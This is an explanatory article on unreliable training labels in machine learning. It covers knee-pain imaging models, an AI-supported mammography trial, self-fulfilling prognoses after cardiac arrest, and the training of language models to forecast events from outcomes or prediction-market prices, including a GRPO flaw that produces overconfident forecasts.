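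The researchers checked for this in several ways. The network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did among Black patients alone and within every other group in the table, which it could not have done just by recognizing race. When two knees hurt equally at the first visit, the one the network scored worse was more likely to be severely painful later. Radiologists' grades for knees with worse scores also tended to worsen slightly more, a result that doesn't depend on what patients report.

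The most telling check was to train the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn how they answer questionnaires. The network still explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size explained 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average.

So the standard grade seems to miss something physical. The figure of 43 percent is less certain. The researchers attribute the network's extra explanatory power to a more diverse training set, which is plausible if some kinds of damage are more common in Black patients. Some of it could instead come from the shortcut described above, and the study can't separate the two because nobody knows which features of the knee the network uses. The figure fell to 31 percent when the researchers tested the network at sites it had not trained on, though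 the standard grade explained only 7 percent there.

Relieving pain is a main purpose of knee replacement, so it is also odd to object here that pain is subjective. The researchers simulated a rule that considers surgery for knees with both severe pain and severe damage. Using the radiologists' grade to judge damage, they found that 11 percent of Black patients' knees qualified, compared with 22 percent using the network's score. The study had no data on how surgeons decide or on whether the additional patients would benefit.

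Using more than the standard grade was not entirely new. Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, had already used both computer-extracted features and manual scores to try to tell painful knees from painless ones. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical article from 2022, takes the 2021 study as its main case because the researchers built the model to remedy a disparity, whereas most earlier work had only detected disparities. However, developers still often train models on the standard grade. For example, the model in Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Model Assists Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis via Determination of K-L Grade*, produces the Kellgren-Lawrence grade.

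### Mammograms: counting cancers instead of agreement

The easiest way to test software that reads mammograms is to measure how often it agrees with radiologists, but this method marks the software wrong when it spots a tumor the radiologists missed. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, instead counted the cancers found.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening supported by a commercial AI system called Transpara. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist then read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what screening found. *Interval cancer,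 sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that doctors diagnosed afterward.

A pathologist makes the final diagnosis of whether a woman has breast cancer by examining tissue from a biopsy or an operation. Doctors take tissue only when they have a reason to, which in screening is usually that a radiologist called the woman back. In MASAI, radiologists called back about 2 percent of women. The other 98 percent had no biopsy, so biopsy results are selective labels, like the records of defendants whom judges released. A clinic that judged its radiologists on biopsy results alone would conclude that they never missed a cancer, because every cancer in those results was found in a woman they had called back.

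Such labels can also count software's correct findings as errors when radiologists missed the tumors. Suppose radiologists screen 1,000 women, call back 20 and find five cancers. The software also flags two women whom the radiologists sent home, both of whom have small tumors. Without biopsies, both flags look like false alarms. If one tumor grows enough for a doctor to diagnose it a year later, the diagnosis will show that the flag was correct, but the other flag will still look like a mistake.

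This is why the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years. The count still leaves out slow tumors that nobody has noticed. But because the trial assigned women to each kind of screening at random, about equal numbers in each group should have had cancer at the start. The researchers could therefore compare the groups without knowing whether each woman had cancer.

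| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, and just under 1.5 percent of women in each group had a false alarm. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so this result is weaker than many retellings suggest. The researchers set out to show that the rate would be no more than 20 percent higher, and they succeeded. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* opens by applying the 12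 percent to aggressive cancers, but the figure covers all interval cancers. The drop for aggressive subtypes was larger, from 59 to 43, although Gommers and colleagues present that comparison only descriptively.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had 65 more known cancers in total. Some of the difference may be chance. Otherwise, either the radiologists working without AI missed growing tumors that will turn up at a later screening, or the AI-supported readings found growths that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis).

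The trial's sensitivity (the share of known cancers found at screening) depends on which explanation is right. If all 65 were dangerous and the other group had as many still undetected, standard reading caught 262 of 420 cancers, or 62 percent, and AI's advantage is larger than it looks. If all 65 were harmless, leaving them out lowers the AI group's figure to 273 of 355, or 77 percent, and the advantage shrinks to about three points. Surgeons usually remove a cancer once it is found, so nobody sees how it would have developed.

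The extra cancers don't look mostly harmless. Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 were invasive, mainly small tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were still confined to where they began, and about half of those were the highest grade. But ScienceBlog points out that neither these early growths nor the slowest-growing type of invasive cancer became less common between screenings, as they should have if screening had merely caught them sooner.

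An interval cancer doesn't always mean that a radiologist made a mistake. The outcome can show that a woman had cancer, but an expert has to judge whether it was visible on her screening images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the three-dimensional screening mammograms of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 17 percent were clear misses and 41 percent had been correctly read as normal.

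Software may also improve mostly on the cancers that radiologists already find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a 2026 study, compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. It gave that score to 44.5 percent of interval cancers, essentially unchanged from 45.0 percent. This could happen if most of a model's examples of cancer came from women whom radiologists had called back, but many of the interval cancers that did not get the highest score may not have been visible yet.

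Several screening programs in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, and researchers are running further trials in Norway, Australia and Britain. MASAI tested one AI system with fairly experienced radiologists over one round of screening. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), its researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so they can't check for a gap like the cost model's. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, found that no trial had yet reported whether AI reduces deaths from breast cancer.

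## Cardiac arrest: predictions that bring about their own outcomes

Every year, American hospitals admit more than 150,000 people whose hearts have stopped and started again. Many arrive in a coma because the brain has gone without oxygen, and around 70 percent die in the hospital (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025, *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*). Doctors have to judge who might still wake up. If they see no chance, most families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

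In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) describe one such patient, a 62-year-old they call Hans. His tests suggest severe brain damage, and his doctor and family decide to stop treatment. Mertens and colleagues think this can be a highly reasonable decision, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out. When a doctor gives up on a patient too early, the death looks like proof that the doctor was right, whereas detaining a harmless defendant only leaves an outcome missing from the court's records.

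### One hundred patients with the same test results

Suppose 100 comatose patients have the same test results, and ten of them would recover with continued treatment. Their doctors believe that patients with these results have no hope of recovery and withdraw life support from all 100. The hospital's records then contain 100 poor prognoses and 100 deaths, though the doctors were wrong about ten patients. A model trained on these records learns a recovery rate of zero. It makes no errors when tested on cases held back from training, because those patients died too, and its predictions give the next doctor another reason to stop treatment. De-Arteaga and Elmer (2023), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, use the term self-fulfilling prophecy for a prediction that makes the predicted outcome more likely.

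Doctors are rarely so uniform. Suppose they continue treatment only for the 20 patients who look most promising at the bedside, and six of those recover. A developer who counts the other 80 as failures gets a recovery rate of 6 percent. Leaving them out gives 30 percent, but brings back the problem of selective labels. The true rate is 10 percent. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a compromise in which outcomes that earlier decisions influenced get less weight. Here that would move the estimate up from 6 toward 30 percent. The estimate would be correct if each patient whose treatment was withdrawn counted as half a patient, but the developer couldn't work out that weight from the records.

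Hospitals do withdraw treatment early enough for this to matter. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 comatose patients at one American hospital. Half of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, but a quarter of the patients who woke and survived took more than 91 hours to wake. In *Late Awakening Is Common in Settings Without Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2022) found that late awakening was common in Korean hospitals that did not withdraw life support.

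The loop also makes good test results hard to interpret. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients over Time* cites a large study in which a standard procedure for predicting poor outcomes made no false predictions when any two kinds of test agreed. But even a useless procedure would have an error rate of zero if doctors withdrew life support from everyone it marked as hopeless.

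### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general mathematical framework for predictions that change their own outcomes. Its opening example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that results when people act on a model with internal numbers $\theta$. The model's performative risk is its average error, $\ell$, on the data it helps to create:

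$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data this one produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

One of their examples, with numbers added here, shows the difference. Suppose 70 percent of patients with a good sign and 30 percent of those with a bad sign would recover if predictions had no influence. But doctors try harder for patients with good predictions, so for every 5 points a prediction is above or below 50 percent, the actual recovery rate rises or falls by 1 point.

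| Model | Prediction for a good sign | Actual recovery rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before anyone used predictions | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Retraining leads to the stable model. The first model's prediction of 70 percent produces a rate of 74 percent, the next model's prediction of 74 percent produces 74.8 percent, and the sequence settles at 75 percent. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, so they are further from the true rates than the stable model's, but they push patients' results toward the extremes, where outcomes are easier to predict.

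Retraining doesn't always settle like this. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the conditions that guarantee it will. The error measure must be smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl), and the data must not respond too strongly to the model ($\epsilon<\gamma/\beta$). Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the data shift when the model changes, $\gamma$ how sharply the bowl curves, and $\beta$ how quickly the slope of the error changes with the data.

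A treatment cutoff can break the last condition, because a tiny change in a prediction can end a patient's treatment. Doctors often use a 1 percent chance of recovery as the cutoff. Suppose a hospital continues treating the 100 identical patients only if its model predicts at least that chance. A model that predicts 10 percent is stable, since the hospital treats everyone and ten recover. A model that predicts zero is also stable, since the hospital treats nobody and nobody recovers. The first model has a mean squared error of 0.09 and the second has no error, so the second is optimal by the definition above, even though ten patients die who would have recovered with treatment.

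### When accuracy improves and patients do worse

That result makes sense because performative risk measures only prediction error. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) work out when a model can harm patients without becoming less accurate. They measure accuracy by AUC, a score of how well a model ranks patients. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before.

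The paper's main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, then treats only the patients who are likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose their treatment, even though their tumors respond better to radiation. The table uses invented figures to show the effect.

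| Policy | Survivors among 100 patients with slow tumors | Survivors among 100 patients with fast tumors | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumors | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, and the model's AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. Conversely, if a hospital starts giving an effective drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack, their risk falls toward everyone else's and the AUC drops. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

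Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would at first reveal the radiotherapy model's error. It predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast tumors would survive, but only 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have improved their decisions, because either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect.

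However, the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain. The retrained model predicts 20 percent survival for fast tumors, which matches the latest data. The hospital keeps withholding radiotherapy, 20 percent of these patients keep surviving, and the warning sign disappears. The model is now stable and well calibrated, with a higher AUC than it had at the start. Better treatment might not break the loop either. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model used to reserve an artificial lung for patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. If the technology improved enough to help the excluded patients, nobody would notice, because none of them would receive it.

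The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. But harmful self-fulfilling models also appeared in simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects. As a remedy, van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

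*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* deals with the case where outcomes are also missing for people whom the model rejects. Its method keeps these people in the training data, but replaces each missing label with a range of possible outcome rates and trains the model against the worst case in that range. Results for similar people whom earlier models accepted can narrow the range. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method got closer to the stable model than the other methods that didn't have the missing labels. But a lender needs to know how much repayment can differ between similar applicants, and it can learn this only by accepting some people whom the model would reject. The method also aims for a stable model, which the hospital example shows can be harmful.

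Police patrols can distort crime records even if they have no effect on crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who chooses between two areas according to their recorded crime and records new crimes only in the area visited. If a visit finds a crime 10 percent of the time in one area and 11 percent in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. In a simulation based on drug use in Oakland, a neighborhood that should have received 56.7 percent of patrols ended up with all of them. Ensign and colleagues fixed this by discarding records in proportion to patrols. If an area gets 90 percent of visits, they drop 90 percent of the crimes found there and 10 percent of those found in the other area, so the remaining records reflect the true crime rates. The fix assumes that officers find crime at its true rate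 wherever they go, and it requires them to visit each area at least occasionally. A similar fix would fail if doctors withdrew life support from every patient with certain test results, because the records would contain no recoveries to reweight.

### Ten labels for the same patients

No record can show what would have happened to patients if doctors had not withdrawn their life support, so developers have to choose how to use these patients' data. Schoeffer and colleagues tested ten ways with data on 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom had died after doctors withdrew life support. For many of the patients whose life support was withdrawn, three experts had each estimated the chance of recovery with continued treatment. The models were all of the same type and differed only in how they used the data on these patients. The table shows five of the ten.

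| How withdrawn patients enter the training data | Share of them given less than a 1% chance |
|---|---|
| All count as unable to recover | 52.0% |
| Left out | 30.1% |
| Each gets the outcome of the most similar patient still treated | 23.4% |
| Average of the three experts' estimates | 6.9% |
| Most hopeful of the three estimates | 0.6% |

All ten models had an AUC of about 0.92 on patients whose outcomes were known, so ordinary testing gives no reason to prefer one. But for nearly a fifth of the withdrawn patients in the test sample, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance of more than 10 percent. Schoeffer and colleagues call this label indeterminacy, meaning that developers have no principled way to choose among the possible labels. One of the other methods used the experts' estimates only where they agreed, as the combined labels for child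 welfare calls did. But it too relied on an unverifiable assumption, that experts who agree are right.

Another option is to treat withdrawal as the moment when observation ended, as medical researchers do when a patient leaves a study early. In *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023) found that models built this way made less pessimistic predictions for patients at high risk of withdrawal than models built by counting every failure to wake as a true outcome. This approach usually assumes that patients whose treatment was withdrawn would have done about as well as similar patients who stayed on it, which is doubtful when doctors choose which patients to stop treating.

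### Training on both outcomes and expert estimates

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on both past outcomes and expert judgments and measured its performance on each separately. They used records of 2,497 patients hospitalized between 2010 and 2022. The outcome was clear for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left the hospital alive, while 342 remained unresponsive or died by neurological criteria. The other 1,429 had no usable outcome. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of these, and 562 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers counted these 562 deaths as unusable because doctors may have held back some treatments.

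The expert estimates came from the study by Elmer and colleagues, in which 38 international specialists met by video in groups of three or four. They examined each patient's records, brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask questions. Each specialist then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left the hospital alive if treatment had continued. Every patient received three to five estimates on a seven-step scale, from no chance to more than 50 percent.

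Shen and colleagues converted each answer to the top of its range, except that the highest step became 75 percent, and took the average. If three experts answered "no chance", "up to 1 percent" and "5 to 10 percent", the patient's target would be (0 + 0.01 + 0.10)/3, or 3.7 percent. They then trained a neural network to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{\sum_{i\in C}w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\bigr)}{\sum_{i\in C}w_i}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{j\in U}\bigl(f_\theta(x_j)-\tilde p_j\bigr)^2$$

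$C$ is the set of patients with known outcomes, $U$ is the set without them, and $f_\theta(x)$ is the predicted chance of recovery. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a patient who recovered and $\omega$ for one who did not. In the second term, $\tilde p_j$ is the experts' average estimate. When $\lambda$ is zero, the experts' estimates have no effect, and raising it pulls the predictions toward them. The researchers tried 42 combinations of $\omega$ and $\lambda$.

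The researchers used three measures. The AUROC (also called the AUC) measures only how well the model ranks patients with known outcomes. The Brier score is the mean squared error for the same patients. For the other patients, they took the average absolute difference between the prediction and $\tilde p_j$.

A model can have a good AUROC and a poor Brier score. Suppose it predicts a 90 and a 60 percent chance of recovery for two patients who recovered, and 40 and 10 percent for two who did not. The AUROC is a perfect 1 and the Brier score is 0.085. Dividing every prediction by ten leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, but the Brier score rises to 0.428 because the predictions for the two patients who recovered are now 9 and 6 percent.

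Something similar happened with the real patients. XGBoost in the table builds gradient-boosted decision trees, like the New York bail model.

| Model | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| XGBoost, others labeled with experts' average | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| XGBoost, others labeled as no recovery | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |
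| Neural network, known outcomes only ($\omega=1$, $\lambda=0$) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderate alignment ($\omega=8$, $\lambda=0.5$) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strong alignment ($\omega=32$, $\lambda=4$) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The first and last neural networks rank patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.884. From the first to the last, the average gap between the network's predictions and the experts' on patients without known outcomes shrinks from 41 percentage points to about 5, but the Brier score worsens from 0.116 to 0.407. Since 68 percent of the patients with known outcomes recovered, predicting a 68 percent chance of recovery for each of them would have scored 0.218. By this measure, the strongly aligned network is much worse than giving every patient the same prediction, and even the moderately aligned one is slightly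 worse.

Expert judgment accounts for only part of the shift between the first and last networks, because the strongly aligned network also counts each observed poor outcome 32 times. Shen and colleagues found that raising $\omega$ alone also lowers predictions and brings them closer to the experts'.

Closeness to the experts is also a weaker sign of good judgment than it seems, because most of their estimates were near zero and assuming no recovery for every patient already comes close. Labeling every unclear case as hopeless is the old practice that creates the loop, yet the XGBoost model that did this came closer to the experts than the one trained on their average estimates (0.140 versus 0.164). The same was true of the other two families of standard models tested.

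An average can also hide what happens to predictions for the patients who matter most. For 225 patients, every expert thought the chance of recovery was above 1 percent. Strong alignment pushed the predictions for these patients down toward 1 percent, along with everyone else's. This improved the average distance but blurred a distinction the experts agreed on.

Some of the conflict between the two targets probably arises because the model has so little information. Its inputs cover only nine facts, such as age, heart rhythm and early response to pain, whereas the experts saw brain scans and much other information. Suppose 25 patients share the same nine facts. Doctors continue treatment for ten, of whom five recover, and experts give the other 15 an average 4 percent chance of recovery. The model has to make the same prediction for all 25, and any number between 4 and 50 percent is wrong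 for both groups. The researchers deliberately kept the inputs simple, but early experiments suggested that adding information about drugs for low blood pressure improved performance.

Shen and colleagues argue that a hospital should choose the trade-off openly, and they don't recommend any one of these models. They also don't treat agreement with the experts as proof that a model is accurate.

### Do the experts escape the loop?

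The experts trained in hospitals where most patients with a poor prognosis died after withdrawal. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that the experts developed their skills "without feedback" about what continued treatment would have achieved. The experts also knew that every patient without a clear outcome had died, which could make recovery seem less plausible in hindsight. Experts at the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than those elsewhere. They may have absorbed their colleagues' pessimism, although Elmer and colleagues suggest that the outsiders may have been less sure.

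But the experts did not just endorse the earlier decisions. In 64 percent of the 1,431 cases they reviewed, at least one expert put the patient's chance of recovery at 1 percent or more, and in 16 percent, all of them did. In 86 percent of cases, every expert put the chance below 10 percent. Still, these estimates are more informative than the deaths alone. Without assumptions about the unclear cases, the share of all patients who could have recovered might be anywhere from 26 to 86 percent.

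Elmer and colleagues also added 30 recovered patients to the reviews without telling the experts. The experts usually gave these patients the highest rating, and no estimate was below the 25-to-50-percent step. This shows that the experts can recognize a recovery, but the test was fairly easy because they saw information up to each patient's discharge, which probably included signs of improvement. A patient who died after two days of treatment never had time to show such signs, and the study could not check the experts' accuracy for those patients.

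Agreement among the experts doesn't prove them right, since they could all have learned the same pessimism from the same kind of deaths. But in 48 percent of cases their estimates fell on different sides of the 1 percent line, and averaging the estimates removes this disagreement from the training data. Elmer and colleagues warn that experts may reason from such different views that their average is meaningless.

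Even a biased estimate can break the loop if it is high enough to keep treatment going. Suppose experts give the 100 identical patients a 3 percent chance of recovery when the true chance is 10 percent. A hospital with a 1 percent cutoff would continue treatment, see ten recoveries, and correct the estimate. If the experts said 0.5 percent, the hospital would stop treatment and would not discover the error. The experts' estimates are therefore hardest to check in the 36 percent of real cases where they all thought the patient had almost no chance of recovery.

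Hospitals that don't withdraw life support could supply some of the missing evidence, as the Korean registry does for late awakening. Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors in such places may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die. An accurate forecast also wouldn't be enough to decide what to do for someone like Hans, because a family can reasonably refuse further treatment even when recovery is possible, if the patient would not have wanted the life that would follow.

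## Forecasting: how events turned out or what the market thought

To train a language model to forecast, researchers give it questions such as "Will SpaceX launch a spacecraft into orbit and bring it back by June 2024?", along with news from before a certain date. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. The training target can be the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It can also be the price on a prediction market, a website such as Polymarket where a crowd bets money on events. That price is a kind of expert assessment. A "yes" share pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents means traders put the chance at about 30 percent.

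Forecasting avoids two problems that made outcomes unreliable in earlier cases. Nearly every question gets an answer eventually, whatever anyone predicted, and a forecast of a rocket launch doesn't affect the launch, whereas a prognosis can change a patient's treatment. But a single outcome is weak evidence of the probability the model should have predicted. If a spacecraft comes back safely, the label is 1 whether the chance of a safe return was 95 percent or 40 percent.

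### Scoring a probability

Training needs a proper scoring rule, so that honest forecasts score best. If an event's true chance is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the average Brier score is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(p-y)^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when $p = q$. The second is luck, which no forecaster can remove. For an event with a 30 percent chance, the second term is 0.21, so even a perfect forecast scores only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

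The log score is $\ln p$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't, and higher is better. Its average is $q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which also peaks at $p = q$. The two scores treat confident mistakes differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 1 percent, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is −4.6. After a forecast of 0.1 percent, the Brier score barely changes, at 0.998, but the log score falls to −6.9. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, found that training was steadier with the Brier score, possibly because the log score, unlike the Brier score, has no worst value.

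Other common measures are easier to misread. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast was on the right side of 50 percent, gives the same credit for 51 percent as for 99. Calibration can reward uninformative forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1 percent chance of becoming pope. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish the favorites from anyone else.

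Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable either, because $q(1-q)$ is much larger for toss-ups than for rare events.

### How many outcomes is a price worth?

Suppose events of a certain type have a 30 percent chance, and a researcher estimates this chance as the share of $n$ independent past cases in which the event happened. The estimate's expected squared error is its variance, $0.3 \times 0.7/n$, or $0.21/n$. If market prices for such events are always 5 percentage points too high, their squared error is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, however many prices the researcher collects. The two errors are equal when $n = 0.21/0.0025 = 84$.

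| Market's consistent error | Squared error | Cases at which outcomes draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 525 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 84 |
| 10 points | 0.0100 | 21 |

The United States would need 336 years to hold 84 presidential elections. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from simulations in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. They recommend training on market prices for questions with few similar cases in the training data, and on outcomes for questions with many.

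Training on outcomes works better than training on market prices only if the market's errors are consistent. If prices are too high on some questions and too low on others, averaging cancels those errors just as it cancels the luck in outcomes, and it does so faster because prices vary less than outcomes, which are recorded as ones and zeros.

The cases also have to be independent, which events from the same period often aren't. One swing in public opinion can decide a dozen Senate races. If the outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance becomes

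$$\frac{0.21}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

which never falls below $0.21\rho$. With a correlation of just 0.01, outcomes need about 520 cases instead of 84 to match a market that is 5 points off. With a correlation of 0.05, they never match it. Lee and colleagues make a related point about economic forecasts, where a model trained only on questions from a boom may do badly in a downturn.

However, a language model doesn't have to learn about each type of event separately. Some lessons apply to almost every question, for example that most dramatic possibilities in the news never happen. A model could learn these lessons from a few thousand varied outcomes, long before it could learn the odds in one kind of election. The arithmetic therefore doesn't show how many outcomes a language model needs.

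Developers can also use a later price as the target. Suppose the chance of a launch is 30 percent in December. A test in February has a 40 percent chance of going well, which would raise the price to 60 percent. If it goes badly, the price will fall to 10 percent. The February price averages 30 percent with a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.21 for the final outcome. If the February market is accurate, 24 such prices give as precise an estimate as 84 outcomes. Lee and colleagues also describe a compromise that Halawi and colleagues used in 2024, which accepts any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome.

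### One thesis, two targets

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a master's-level thesis at Oxford, Levy (2025) trained small language models on both targets, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the model answer the same question several times (usually 16 here), then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

The first experiment used school math problems with answers between 25 and 75, so that Levy knew the right number. One version of the training rewarded the model for getting close to that number. A second treated the number as a probability and drew a random outcome from it. If the answer was 40, the label had a 40 percent chance of being 100 and was otherwise 0. A third rewarded the model only for writing its answer in the right format.

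After 512 problems, the model trained on the true numbers was correct about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 67.5 percent for the format-only model and an average of about 65 percent for the models trained on random outcomes. Levy concluded that the noise in the outcomes usually hurt performance.

Levy then trained models on the current prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest markets, with a short summary of the news for each question. Levy measured forecasts by the average log score they would get if the market's probabilities were correct. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.66 to −0.42, and two larger ones reached −0.31 and −0.41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger general model, scored −0.62 on the same questions. Size made no clear difference after training, and Levy suspected that the short summaries were limiting all the models. With longer summaries,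 Claude improved more than the small models did.

This is a good result for a small model, but the models were both trained and scored on market prices. The experiment therefore shows that they learned to agree with the market, not that they learned to predict events better than Claude.

Training on outcomes failed. Levy used resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, and let the models look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50 percent to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Levy blamed the noise in the outcomes. But the outcome experiment also used different questions and a different source of information from the price experiment, so training on outcomes instead of prices may not have been the cause.

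In a note dated October 25, 2026, Levy added that the experiments had used a standard version of GRPO with a known flaw, which Levy now believes "weakens the outcome-based results".

### The flaw in the training method

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The division is harmless for many math problems, but *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that it makes forecasts overconfident when the outcome depends on chance.

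Take an event with an 80 percent chance. Half of the model's answers are 80 percent, which is right, and half are 90 percent.

| | Event happens (80% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for answering 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Brier score for answering 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Standard GRPO's credit for answering 90% | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The Brier score correctly favors 80 percent because it penalizes the overconfident answer heavily on the rare misses. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks those large losses and enlarges the small gains until both count as one unit. The credit then depends only on which answer scores better more often, which is 90 percent. The same would happen between 90 and 95 percent, and so on up to the highest number the model can give.

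Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive the target that the flawed method puts in place of the true chance $q$. For a yes-or-no question and a large group of answers, it is roughly

$$\tilde q=\frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1+(1-q)/\sigma_0}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the spread of the group's scores if the event happens and $\sigma_0$ the spread if it doesn't. When the answers all lie close to some forecast $p$, this simplifies for both the Brier and the log score. The odds of the false target are the odds of $q$ multiplied by the odds of $p$. An honest forecast of 80 percent has odds of 4 to 1, so the method pulls it toward odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent. From there it pulls the forecast toward 98 percent.

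Bereket and Leskovec saw this happen in a simulation with 10,000 questions. Standard GRPO pushed forecasts to the lowest available number when the true chance was below 50 percent and to the highest when it was above. The average gap between forecast and actual rates was 24 percentage points with the division and 0.2 points without it. Accuracy was 75 percent either way, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. They found a similar pattern with a language model that predicted the results of real gene experiments, where the gap was 29 points with the division and 4 without.

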